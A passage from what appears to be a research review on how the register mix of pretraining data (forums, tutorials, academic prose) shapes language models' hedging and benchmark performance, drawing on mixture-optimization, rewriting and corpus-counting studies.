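0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100) = 0.11%,

and the hedge rate is 5.03%. The table shows what happens when a developer doubles A's share.

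| The prompt fits | Hedge rate, A at 10% | Hedge rate, A at 20% | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 100 times better | 5.03% | 5.06% | 0.03 |
| Both equally well | 7.5% | 10% | 2.5 |
| A 6 times better | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| A 100 times better | 27.9% | 29.0% | 1.1 |

Shares therefore matter most when the prompt leaves the register unclear. The effect is largest for a prompt that mildly favors A, because this roughly offsets A's rarity and leaves the two registers about equally likely.

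The register of a prompt quickly becomes clear. If each word is 10% more probable in register B than in register A, and the words count as independent evidence, 50 words favor B by about 117 to 1. This would explain why base models continue a 500-word passage in its style so well, whatever their training mixture.

### Do models fall back on the shares?

The most direct test is to have a base model write without a prompt. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gave models only a beginning-of-text token and collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each. A classifier sorted these into web text, code, books, reference and academic writing. Across models, the share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.916 with the documented share of web data in pretraining. Correlations were weaker for stylistic features such as sentence length, which are closer to hedging than text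 type is. The high correlation means that models trained on a larger share of web data tend to write more web-like text, but the two shares aren't necessarily equal.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits the formula less well. The study pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical documents and sets of solved problems, each set with a recognizable format. One model trained on the TinyGSM set and on four passes over the OpenMathInstruct1 set. On test questions, 28% of its solutions were in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favor of OpenMathInstruct1. According to the formula, doubling the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 should double these odds, raising its share of the solutions in the two formats to 82%. In fact, the proportions stayed about the same. Repeating the same problems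 may not have the same effect as adding new ones, so the result doesn't refute the formula, but it is a reason not to trust the formula's exact numbers.

### Does a chat prompt leave the register open?

For a base model, a user's question resembles the start of a forum thread, a support page or an interview. Registers that the prompt doesn't resemble have almost no weight in the formula, so the share of recipes or research articles hardly matters. The ratio among the few remaining registers does matter, and filters can change it a lot. The DCLM-fasttext filter, for example, raises the ratio of Q&A forums to customer support from about one to one to nearly nine to one. If forum users hedged 30% of their claims and support staff 5% (invented rates), and a prompt fitted both registers equally well, this filter would raise the model's hedge rate from 17.5% to about 27%.

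After post-training, by contrast, an assistant receives the user's message inside a chat template, which marks whose turn it is. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models openings such as "Let's break this down." without a template. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, Llama models often wrote fiction, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. With a template, models tended instead to ask a short question about what the user wanted, evidently because the template marks the next text as an assistant's reply.

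A chat prompt therefore leaves little doubt about the kind of text, but it may leave the tone open. If a user asks whether yellow tomato leaves mean too much water, an assistant could answer "possibly", as a gardener on a forum might, or "yes", as a fertilizer company might. If the post-training data contain few replies to questions like this, the model may take its tone from the web pages that its answer most resembles. This is the most plausible way for register shares in the pretraining data to affect an assistant, but none of the experiments above tests it.

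### What post-training does to the weights

The formula predicts that the rate rises gradually with the share. Post-training may make the change more abrupt. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on prompts such as "Think of a food". A base model spreads its probability over many foods, while a post-trained model concentrates it on a few. If the same happens with tone, doubling a register's share might have no effect unless it makes that register the most likely one, in which case the effect could be large.

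Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 soon wrote almost only TinyGSM-style solutions. The model with eight passes switched to OpenMathInstruct1-style solutions, although its TinyGSM-style solutions had been more accurate at the start. The change in the pretraining mixture had barely affected the base model's behavior, but it determined which format dominated after reinforcement learning.

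In most runs, however, the winning format was the one that had given the most accurate answers. The winning format also depended on model size. Models with 150 million parameters usually settled on TinyGSM's code, while models with a billion usually settled on solutions in ordinary language. When Zhao and colleagues used a stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the models still produced some solutions in another format.

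The shares in post-training data can also affect behavior. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned two ways of reasoning went through reinforcement learning on different mixtures of two problem types. Afterward, each model used one of the ways about as often as the problems suited to it had appeared in the mixture. For reasoning, then, the later mixture can largely replace the earlier one in determining how often a model uses each way. This may not hold for hedging or deference, since a reward for correct answers doesn't directly favor either.

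Post-training also affects some registers more than others. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with its completion version, fiction shifted most on the first two of Biber's dimensions, while press and academic texts stayed about the same. A register's share of the pretraining corpus could therefore still affect some kinds of reply after post-training, but not others.

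### Separating register from everything that comes with it

Suppose a developer doubles the share of forum threads and the finished model hedges more. The added threads may contain more questions about health, where people have good reason to be unsure. They may be badly edited, they are mostly written by amateurs, and many may come from a few large sites with their own customs. Topic, quality, author or source could each explain the extra hedging.

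Topic is the easiest of these to hold constant because it is nearly independent of format in Common Crawl. An experimenter can choose forum threads and pages in other formats that cover the same mix of topics. Quality is harder to hold constant because quality filters partly select by format. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the topic and format shares of FineWeb-Edu's selection, they kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit on tests. Matching two corpora on quality scores may therefore also remove some of the difference in register.

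Who writes a text can't be fully separated from its register, even in principle. In Biber and Conrad's definition, the participants are part of the situation, so a forum where only physicians wrote would arguably be a different register. It still makes sense to ask whether an effect comes from who writes or from how they address each other, but answering that requires comparing more than two groups of pages.

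Comparisons between finished models are the least informative evidence. Liu and colleagues documented 92 open base models and found that those with more web data tended to score lower on truthfulness. Web data could be the cause, perhaps because forums repeat misconceptions, but the models came from many developers, who also chose different filters, sources and architectures. "Web data" also includes nearly every register, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one register.

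The effect of a single register is also hard to isolate, because raising its share always lowers the share of others. Myntti and colleagues built several mixtures with equal parts. When they added narrative text to a mixture of four registers, the original four fell from a quarter each to a fifth. When they also added discussion, those five fell to a sixth each. If a model gets worse after such a step, the new text may be harmful, or the text it replaced may have been useful.

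Adding text from one register can make a behavior more or less common, depending on which register it replaces. If a register with hedge rate h₁ replaces a share d of the corpus that had hedge rate h₂, the average rate changes by d × (h₁ − h₂). With invented rates of 10% for instructions, 30% for forums and 2% for sales pages, ten points of added instructions lower the average by 2 points if they replace forum text and raise it by 0.8 points if they replace sales pages. It is better to run the experiment several times, removing a different register each time, than to keep all the old text and train for longer, which also changes the amount of training.

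### Rewriting the same pages in different styles

The cleanest design is to rewrite one set of pages in different registers. An experimenter has a language model turn each page into, say, a forum post and a tutorial, then trains a separate model on each version. The two versions share the same topics, original sources, and rewriting model. The experimenter also knows exactly which text replaced which.

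Researchers already rewrite pretraining data on a large scale, mainly to train models more cheaply. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrase web passages in four styles: simple language for toddlers, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult language, and questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because longer rewrites often lost information. Mixing rewritten and original text in equal parts made pretraining about three times faster.

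One result from Maini and colleagues comes close to measuring behavior. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, a model trained only on question-and-answer rewrites scored 43.0%, while one trained only on Wikipedia-style rewrites of the same source scored 36.3%. They suggest that the rewriting model, which was already an assistant, corrects misconceptions as it rephrases. That would explain the gap between the two styles only if it corrected more misconceptions when writing questions and answers. A simpler explanation is that TruthfulQA consists of questions, which suits a model trained on questions.

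Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, many of them on Wikipedia-style or question-and-answer rewrites. With one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text, models reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. Their main measure, average loss on held-out text, could easily miss a change in hedging because hedges are too rare to affect the average much.

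*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared more styles. The researchers rewrote educational web pages with a small Gemma model, mixed the rewrites with original pages in equal parts, and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Style of the rewritten half | Average score |
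|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| No rewriting | 11.82 |

Style matters for these scores, since repeated runs differed by at most about half a point. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from training text that resembles the format of the tests. The choice of rewriting model mattered too. Rewrites by SmolLM2 gave an average score of 16.55 across four styles, compared with 14.49 for rewrites by Qwen 3. In a sample of 10,000 math rewrites, 7,619 of Qwen's began with "Problem:". A model trained on rewritten text may therefore learn the rewriting model's writing patterns along with the register.

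Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, varied the rewritten share R from zero to one. The lowest loss they expect at a given R, however large the model and its training data, is

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R),

where E₀, λₙ, λₛ, ρₙ and ρₛ are constants that they estimate from training runs. This is the sum-to-one problem in mathematical form. As R grows, the first logarithm shrinks because there is less natural text, and the second grows because there is more rewritten text. The best balance depends on the task. With their largest computing budget, it was 32% rewritten text for predicting general web text, but 100% for mathematics and code.

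Their results also show a limit of the simple mixture formula. The rewrites were FAQs, tables, tutorials and math problems, and none were forum threads. Yet the model trained on 32% rewrites predicted Reddit text better than the model trained on none (1.022 bits per byte against 1.089, where lower is better). So the share of one register can change how well a model handles another, while the example above treats each register's hedge rate as fixed.

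Rewriting a text can also change its content. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriting model trained to stay faithful to its source. It argues that question-and-answer generation without such a constraint probably helps largely because the generator adds its own knowledge. Models also imitate registers imperfectly, as Nieth and colleagues found, so a rewritten forum post may sound partly like an assistant.

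These rewriting experiments measured loss and benchmark scores, not how often the trained models hedge, how well calibrated they are or whether they give in to users. Testing the effect of hedging would also need a more careful design, because a hedge is part of a text's content as well as its style. If a forum user writes that a cold radiator "might be the thermostat" and the rewritten tutorial says "Replace the thermostat", the rewrite has changed the register but also strengthened the claim. An experimenter could write each page as a forum post and as a tutorial, each with and without the hedge. Comparing models trained on the four versions would separate the effect of the hedges from that of the rest of the register.

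## What changing the register mixture does to capabilities

Two teams have trained models on deliberately different register mixtures. Myntti and colleagues trained models on single registers and on simple combinations, while Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture of formats. Both teams scored their models on multiple-choice tests by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The models never wrote replies, and neither team measured hedging, confidence or sycophancy.

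### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained 19 models, using the architecture and settings from the experiments used to develop FineWeb. They trained twelve on one kind of text each: the nine main registers, the subregisters News and Description, and the hybrid of How-to-Instructions and Informational Description. They trained five more on equal-part mixtures and two baselines on random samples of HPLT v2 and FineWeb. Each run took 84 hours on 128 GPUs.

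The nine benchmarks test different abilities. In HellaSwag, the model chooses a sensible ending for a passage, and in WinoGrande it works out what a pronoun refers to. PIQA is about handling physical objects and SIQA about social situations. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU covers 57 subjects such as anatomy and US politics. Random guessing would average about 31% across the nine.

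The appendix gives two averages for each model. The main one, A, counts MMLU as one benchmark of nine. The other, B, counts each MMLU subject separately, which makes 65 tests. The MMLU score isn't listed, but it follows from the two:

MMLU = (65B − 9A) / 56.

| Training text | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | MMLU, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (baseline) | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Instructions–information hybrid | 46.5 | 29.1 |
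| HPLT v2 (baseline) | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Description | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| Opinion | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| How-to-Instructions | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Narrative | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| Informational Description | 43.7 | 31.7 |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1 | 27.7 |
| Spoken | 42.2 | 28.5 |
| News | 41.8 | 28.6 |
| Informational Persuasion | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| Machine Translation | 37.4 | 26.6 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 | 25.8 |

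Register affects how much a model improves during training. After 2 billion tokens, all these models scored between 32% and 35%. By the end of training, the HPLT v2 baseline had gained 11.6 points and the Informational Persuasion model 5.7.

No main register alone matches the HPLT v2 baseline, which has all the registers in their natural proportions. The hybrid does slightly better than the baseline, even though How-to-Instructions and Informational Description both do worse. Opinion does surprisingly well, given that developers don't usually think of reviews, opinion blogs and sermons as high-quality training text. News does surprisingly poorly. It scores 2.4 points below Narrative, the main register it belongs to, so the blogs and fiction in Narrative evidently make up for it. Myntti and colleagues note that this contradicts a 2025 study of Norwegian models by de la Rosa and colleagues.

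The ranking depends on how one averages the scores. If every MMLU subject counted separately, as the evaluation software does by default, Informational Description would have the highest score of all 19 models, and the hybrid would fall below the HPLT v2 baseline. Myntti and colleagues have a good reason not to count them separately, since MMLU would then make up 88% of the average, and models this small score on it only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing. But the finding that no main register beats the full mix holds only with their average.

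### Different registers for different tests

Most registers produce models that do well on some tests and badly on others. The How-to-Instructions model beats almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but is among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The Informational Description model is strong on MMLU and ARC Challenge and mediocre on most other tests. The Narrative model does well on SIQA and WinoGrande but barely beats guessing on ARC Challenge. The Opinion model does well on WinoGrande, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, perhaps because people who give advice or argue online often explain why others act as they do.

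Some of these strengths may exist because the training text resembles the test. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, so a model trained on instructional text has an advantage there that it might not have on a similar test built from novels. Myntti and colleagues also point out that test questions may have leaked onto the web, and that the classifier might have put most of the leaked pages in one register.

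The benchmarks also don't measure most of what a model could learn from some registers. A model trained on song lyrics might write good verse, but none of the nine benchmarks tests for that. Interactive Discussion includes forum threads in which people often correct each other and ask for clarification. These skills are useful for an assistant, but a multiple-choice science test doesn't measure them. The register's low score is therefore weak evidence that developers should remove it.

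The hybrid of How-to-Instructions and Informational Description usually scores between the two, closer to the better one. On OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande it beats both. Pages that both explain something and tell the reader what to do may have qualities that neither register has alone. Myntti and colleagues didn't match the datasets on writing quality or range of topics, so the hybrid may also score well just because its pages are better written or cover more topics.

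### What the equal-part mixtures can show

The five mixtures start with the hybrid, How-to-Instructions and Description in equal parts, and each later mixture adds one register. If mixing had no effect of its own, a mixture's score should be roughly the average of its parts' individual scores. The table compares each mixture's score with that average.

| Mixture | Score (%) | Average of its parts (%) | Difference |
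|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, How-to-Instructions, Description | 46.56 | 45.45 | +1.11 |
| The same plus Opinion | 47.51 | 45.25 | +2.26 |
| The same plus Narrative | 47.23 | 45.03 | +2.20 |
| The same plus Interactive Discussion | 46.36 | 44.70 | +1.66 |
| The same plus Spoken | 46.47 | 44.35 | +2.12 |

Every mixture scores higher than the average of its parts, so variety seems to add one or two points. The best mixture also scores almost a point higher than FineWeb.

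Adding a register also reduces the share of the earlier ones, so a fall in the score doesn't show that the new text is harmful. The evidence that Opinion helps is fairly convincing, because adding it raised the score by 0.95 points even though it replaced a quarter of the text from three registers that each score at least as well as Opinion when used alone.

The evidence that Interactive Discussion hurts performance is weaker. Adding it lowered the score by 0.87 points, but based on the averages in the table, dilution alone would lower it by 0.33. Adding Spoken afterward raised the score by 0.11, so the whole drop came with Interactive Discussion. Myntti and colleagues describe drops from adding both registers, which holds for Spoken only in the sense that the mixture containing both still scores below the one with neither.

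Each dataset has only one training run, so small differences mean little. If scores vary between runs by about half a point, as Niklaus and colleagues saw on other tests, the changes from adding Narrative and Spoken are too small to interpret. The changes from adding Opinion and Interactive Discussion are larger, but they would be more convincing with two or three runs each.

Another problem is that the mixtures may beat the HPLT v2 baseline partly because none of them contains the three worst registers, Informational Persuasion, Machine Translation and Lyrical, which together make up about a quarter of HPLT v2. A random sample of HPLT v2 without those three registers would have tested this.

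Repetition is less of a concern. Myntti and colleagues had only 70 billion tokens of the hybrid, 32 billion of Spoken and 20 billion of Lyrical, so the models went through these datasets about 1.4, 3 and 5 times. Earlier research suggests that up to four passes do little harm. Only the Lyrical model exceeded that, and it did badly even in its first pass. The mixtures contained no repeated text.

### Searching for the best mixture of formats

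Myntti and colleagues tried five mixtures and say they weren't looking for the best one. Wettig and colleagues did look for it, using a method called RegMix, which another team had developed. They applied it to the 24 WebOrganizer formats as follows:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the formats and trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each.
2. They measured how well each small model predicts the right answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions. The measure is bits per byte, a loss adjusted for the length of the answer.
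3. They fitted a regression that predicts this loss from the 24 weights. It combines many small decision trees, so it can represent effects that aren't straight lines.
4. They searched millions of possible mixtures for the one with the best prediction.

If π is a candidate mixture, p the corpus's own mixture and f the loss that the regression predicts, the search minimizes

f(π) + 0.002 × KL(p ‖ π).

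The second term discourages extreme mixtures with a penalty that grows as π moves away from the corpus. No format could exceed 6.5 times its natural share so that the final training run wouldn't need to repeat pages. The 512 small models together took about as much computing time as two of the final models.

To check the regression, Wettig and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured losses on 50 held-out mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.91 for formats. The next table shows the shares of ten formats in the mixtures derived from the regression.

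| Format | Corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| News article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
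| Q&A forum | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

MMLU and HellaSwag scores benefit from very different text. Optimizing only for MMLU would multiply the share of academic writing by six, while optimizing only for HellaSwag would reduce it. In the mixture optimized for both tests, tutorials and academic writing come close to the limit of 6.5 times their natural share, so the search might have raised them further without that limit.

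Wettig and colleagues then trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. They used the same nine benchmarks as Myntti and colleagues but gave the models five worked examples per question, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

| How the training text was chosen | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 51.6 |
| Best mixture of automatic clusters | 53.2 |
| Best mixture of formats | 53.4 |
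| Best mixture of topics | 53.7 |
| Best mixture of topics and formats | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and best mixture | 56.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 55.1 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter and best mixture | 56.1 |

Changing only the format shares raised scores on eight of the nine benchmarks and lowered the SIQA score from 49.9% to 47.4%. Seven of the nine were not used to choose the mixture, so fitting the mixture to the benchmarks doesn't fully explain the gain.

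Topics and formats together give 576 combinations, too many for RegMix to handle reliably. Wettig and colleagues instead optimized the two separately and multiplied the results:

P(topic, format) = P(topic) × P(format).

If the best share of tutorials is 20% and the best share of health pages is 7%, health tutorials make up 1.4% of the combined mixture. This assumes that a format is equally useful for every topic, which probably isn't quite true. But the combined mixture gained 3.0 points over the random sample, compared with 1.8 for formats alone and 2.1 for topics alone, so the two gains mostly add up.

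### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, instructions and exposition were better training data than product pages, news and transcripts. The agreement makes this finding considerably more credible because the teams used different corpora, classifiers and experimental designs.

The Opinion register helped in the mixtures of Myntti and colleagues, but the best mixture for both tests contains almost no user reviews. Reviews are only one part of Opinion, so if both results are right, its benefit probably comes from blogs and advice.

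Interactive Discussion may also combine useful and less useful text. CORE puts both Q&A forums and comment sections in this register, but the best mixture for both tests has 3.5 times the natural share of Q&A forums and fewer comment sections. Because comment sections are far more common, training on the register would include few of the useful pages. These explanations depend on small formats, for which the regression is least reliable, and Wettig and colleagues warn that the recommended mixtures are sensitive to noise.

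### How much of a filter's benefit is its mixture

Wettig and colleagues also tested the models they had trained on pages chosen at random in the same topic or format proportions as a filter's selection. The table shows how much of each filter's gain in average score these models retained.

| Shares copied from the filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| Topics only | 29% | 9% |
| Formats only | 33% | 16% |
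| Topics and formats | 84% | 35% |

The mixture apparently accounts for most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit, while most of DCLM-fasttext's comes from choosing particular pages within a topic and format, such as the clearest plumbing tutorials. The percentages are rough. FineWeb-Edu's whole gain is only 2.6 points, so a half-point error in one run would change its 84% by about 20 percentage points.

Adjusting format shares alone recovers at most a third of the gain. Register is therefore one of several factors that determine how useful a text is for training, and probably not the most important. It is still easy to adjust, and adjusting it together with topic improved both filters.

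### Can small experiments predict large ones?

All these models are tiny by current standards, and developers want to know what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. *Olmix*, by Chen and colleagues, gives some support for using small models. The team trained small and larger models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. Rankings from models with a million parameters matched those from billion-parameter models rather poorly, with a correlation of 0.73. With 15 million parameters or more, the correlation was above 0.89. By that standard, the 50-million-parameter models in the WebOrganizer experiments were large enough.

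Results from models with a billion parameters may not hold at larger scales. The K2-Horizon team's ranking of three candidate mixtures differed between its small models and its prediction for 31 billion parameters.

Training settings can also change a ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web corpus, one deduplicated more strictly than the other. The less strict version gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and the best value depends on the data. Myntti and colleagues used the same settings for every register, as most researchers do to keep comparisons fair. Different settings are unlikely to put Lyrical ahead of Description,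 but they might well change the order of Opinion, How-to-Instructions and Narrative, which are within a point of each other.

Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model and a carefully tuned billion-parameter model above 0.95. Nobody seems to have tried this learning-rate method on datasets sorted by register.

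Repetition becomes more important in long training runs. If a run has T tokens, a source has n tokens and its share of the mixture is h, the model goes through that source T × h / n times. A small source that may not repeat in a short test may repeat dozens of times in the full run, which makes a large share less useful. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing a small set of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For their largest model, a test with one sixteenth of the full run's tokens missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth, so that T and n shrank together, the error fell to 10 points.

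The supply of instructional text could limit how far developers can follow the WebOrganizer results. HPLT v2 has about 100 billion tokens of How-to-Instructions. A model trained on 6 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Olmo 3, would need 1.2 trillion tokens of instructions for a 20% share, or about 12 passes through those in HPLT v2. Developers would have to find more instructions elsewhere, generate them with a language model, or settle for a smaller share.

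### Newer mixing methods

Most mixing research since WebOrganizer has focused on topics and sources. The final Olmix mixture improved results by about 12% over natural proportions and reached the same performance in a third of the training steps, but Olmix divided its web pages only by topic. In a survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which dividing a corpus by topic instead of by source produced better models with the same mixing method and training budget. The way a corpus is divided seems to affect what mixing can achieve, which is a reason to divide by format as well.

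Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, did include it. They used the WebOrganizer corpus and compared 24 topics with the 288 largest combinations of topic and format. With that many parts, RegMix's random mixtures all stay close to the corpus average, so the small models barely differ and the regression has little to learn from. Baniecki and colleagues instead gave each small model a mixture in which nearly every part is either absent or at its maximum. A simple formula then fits the results:

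predicted score = β₁π₁ + β₂π₂ + … + β₂₈₈π₂₈₈.

Here π₁ to π₂₈₈ are each part's share of the mixture, and each β measures how valuable a part is. The best mixture includes the most valuable part up to its maximum, then the next most valuable, and so on until the token budget is full.

| Division of the corpus | Method | ARC accuracy (%) | HellaSwag accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 topics | Natural proportions | 43.7 | 54.3 |
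| 24 topics | RegMix | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| 24 topics | LinMix | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| 288 topic–format pairs | Natural proportions | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| 288 topic–format pairs | RegMix | 44.9 | 54.7 |
| 288 topic–format pairs | LinMix | 51.1 | 61.5 |

Adding format to the LinMix division raised HellaSwag accuracy by 4.7 points and left ARC accuracy almost unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that HellaSwag benefits from tutorials, while choosing the right topics may be enough for science questions. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the 288-part version also used more small models, and larger ones, and each final model was trained only once.

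Rewriting experiments also show that a style can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Niklaus and colleagues raised benchmark scores by rewriting pages as FAQs. But Roberts and colleagues found that models trained on rewrites that were all FAQs predicted general text worse than models trained on rewrites in the other three styles, at all ten proportions they tried. FAQs may teach a model to answer test questions while giving it less practice with ordinary prose.

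### Evidence from other languages

Myntti and colleagues worked only in English, partly because English has the best-established benchmarks. Nobody appears to have repeated their single-register experiment in another language, although *HPLT 3.0* now has register labels for many languages.

The closest follow-up is *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French. The researchers took a 1.35-billion-parameter model already trained on French, trained it further on Québec texts, and then repeated the further training with one genre removed at a time. Removing 15 million tokens of literary text lowered the score on a test of regional expressions from 33.7% to 28.3%. Removing twice as much Wikipedia text made no difference. Scores on a grammar test stayed within a point of each other whichever genre was removed.

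The literary works are old enough to be in the public domain, and the researchers suggest that traditional expressions are more common in them than in news or encyclopedia articles. If so, a small amount of text can matter a lot when it is the model's main source for something it needs to learn, while abilities that any genre can teach, such as basic grammar, hardly depend on the mixture.

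## Hedging in corpora and in model output

The evidence on hedging comes from researchers who counted hedges in human text and in the replies of trained models, not from experiments that varied the mix of registers in pretraining data. Both counts depend on which words the researchers treat as hedges.

### Types of hedges and boosters

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) sorted about fifty expressions of certainty and uncertainty into categories from linguistics. The examples in the table are invented.

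| Type | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator | Makes the content less exact | The roof is sort of leaking |
| Plausibility shield | Lowers the writer's commitment | I think the roof is leaking |
| Evidential | Gives the source of the claim | The neighbor says the roof is leaking |
| Booster | Raises the writer's commitment | The roof is definitely leaking |
| Factive verb | Presupposes that the claim is true | We realize the roof is leaking |

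Only plausibility shields, such as "I think", clearly weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. A roofer who writes that "about 40 tiles are missing" may be completely sure of it, and linguists disagree about whether words like "about" are also hedges. Evidentials can weaken a claim ("rumor says") or strengthen it ("according to the latest research").

People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, point out that a hedge can invite a partner's input or soften criticism. Some hedges are closer to deference than to uncertainty. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite research finding that speakers hedge more with a manager or teacher than with an equal.

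### Why word counts mislead

Most researchers count hedges by matching words against a list. For example, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, counts hedges and boosters this way, "not by any judgment of what a word is doing in context". This method counts a hedge in "Visitors may park here", although "may" here gives permission rather than expressing doubt. Similarly, "kind of" is a hedge in "kind of slow" but not in "a kind of owl".

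Booster lists are probably even less reliable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares advice from human and model persuaders. The humans used hedging terms roughly 40% more often. The booster results were inconsistent, perhaps because the list included "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses.

Negation can turn a booster into a hedge. Zhou and colleagues examined 100 uses of "100%" in question-and-answer posts from the Pile. Of these, 44 were negated, including 22 that expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 expressed complete certainty. Ulmer and colleagues therefore subtract negated forms from their counts. They also subtract words that contain a marker, such as "impossible", which contains "possible".

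van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use only markers that worked reliably in their material. They subtract uncertainty markers from confidence markers and report the difference per 100 words. This is convenient for comparing versions of the same explanation, but a text with three of each gets the same score as a text with none.

Researchers also classify the same words differently. Zhou and colleagues treat "I believe" and "it should be" as weakeners, while Ulmer and colleagues list "I believe" and "should" as strengtheners, along with "likely", "will" and "fact". Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reply. Counting markers also gives each one equal weight, although people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%.

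Finally, a word list misses certainty expressed without a marker, as in the flat answer about the library, so a low booster count is not evidence of caution.

### How often different kinds of text hedge

*Conversation and speech in American English*, a case study from Lancaster University, applies Biber's features to 31 conversations, 14 samples of public speech and 80 academic texts. It reports standardized scores rather than rates. General hedges have a mean of 1.24 per 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1.46. Conversation scores 1.08, so its rate is 1.24 + 1.08 × 1.46, or about 2.8 per 1,000 tokens. The table gives approximate rates converted this way.

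| Feature, per 1,000 tokens | Conversation | Public speech | Academic prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hedges ("maybe", "sort of") | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Possibility modals ("may", "could") | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Emphatics ("really", "for sure") | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Amplifiers ("completely", "very") | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.5–1.8 |

This calculation gives 1.0 for hedges in academic prose, but that would make the average across all texts higher than the reported 1.24. Texts without hedges apparently counted as average instead of below average, which also explains the range for amplifiers. A rate of about 0.5 for hedges fits the reported average better.

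People use the hedges on this list roughly three to six times as often in conversation as in academic prose. But the list has only seven expressions and leaves out "perhaps" and "probably". The frequency of possibility modals differs much less between the registers, and academic writers use "seem" and "appear" the most. Academic writers may therefore hedge nearly as much as people in conversation, but with different words.

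Gries and David, in *This is kind of / sort of interesting*, analyzed 4,825 uses of "kind of" and "sort of" as hedges in the British National Corpus. About 79% were in speech, although speech makes up about a tenth of that corpus. They also cite a finding that Americans use "kind of" about five times as often as British speakers do. A corpus with more American text could therefore appear to contain more hedging than another corpus with the same mix of registers.

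Pretraining corpora contain little transcribed conversation, so counts from web forums are more relevant. Zhou and colleagues counted five hedging phrases and seven boosting phrases in the Pile's text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table shows the totals with and without the most common phrase of each kind.

| Phrases per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
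| Hedges | 222 | 436 |
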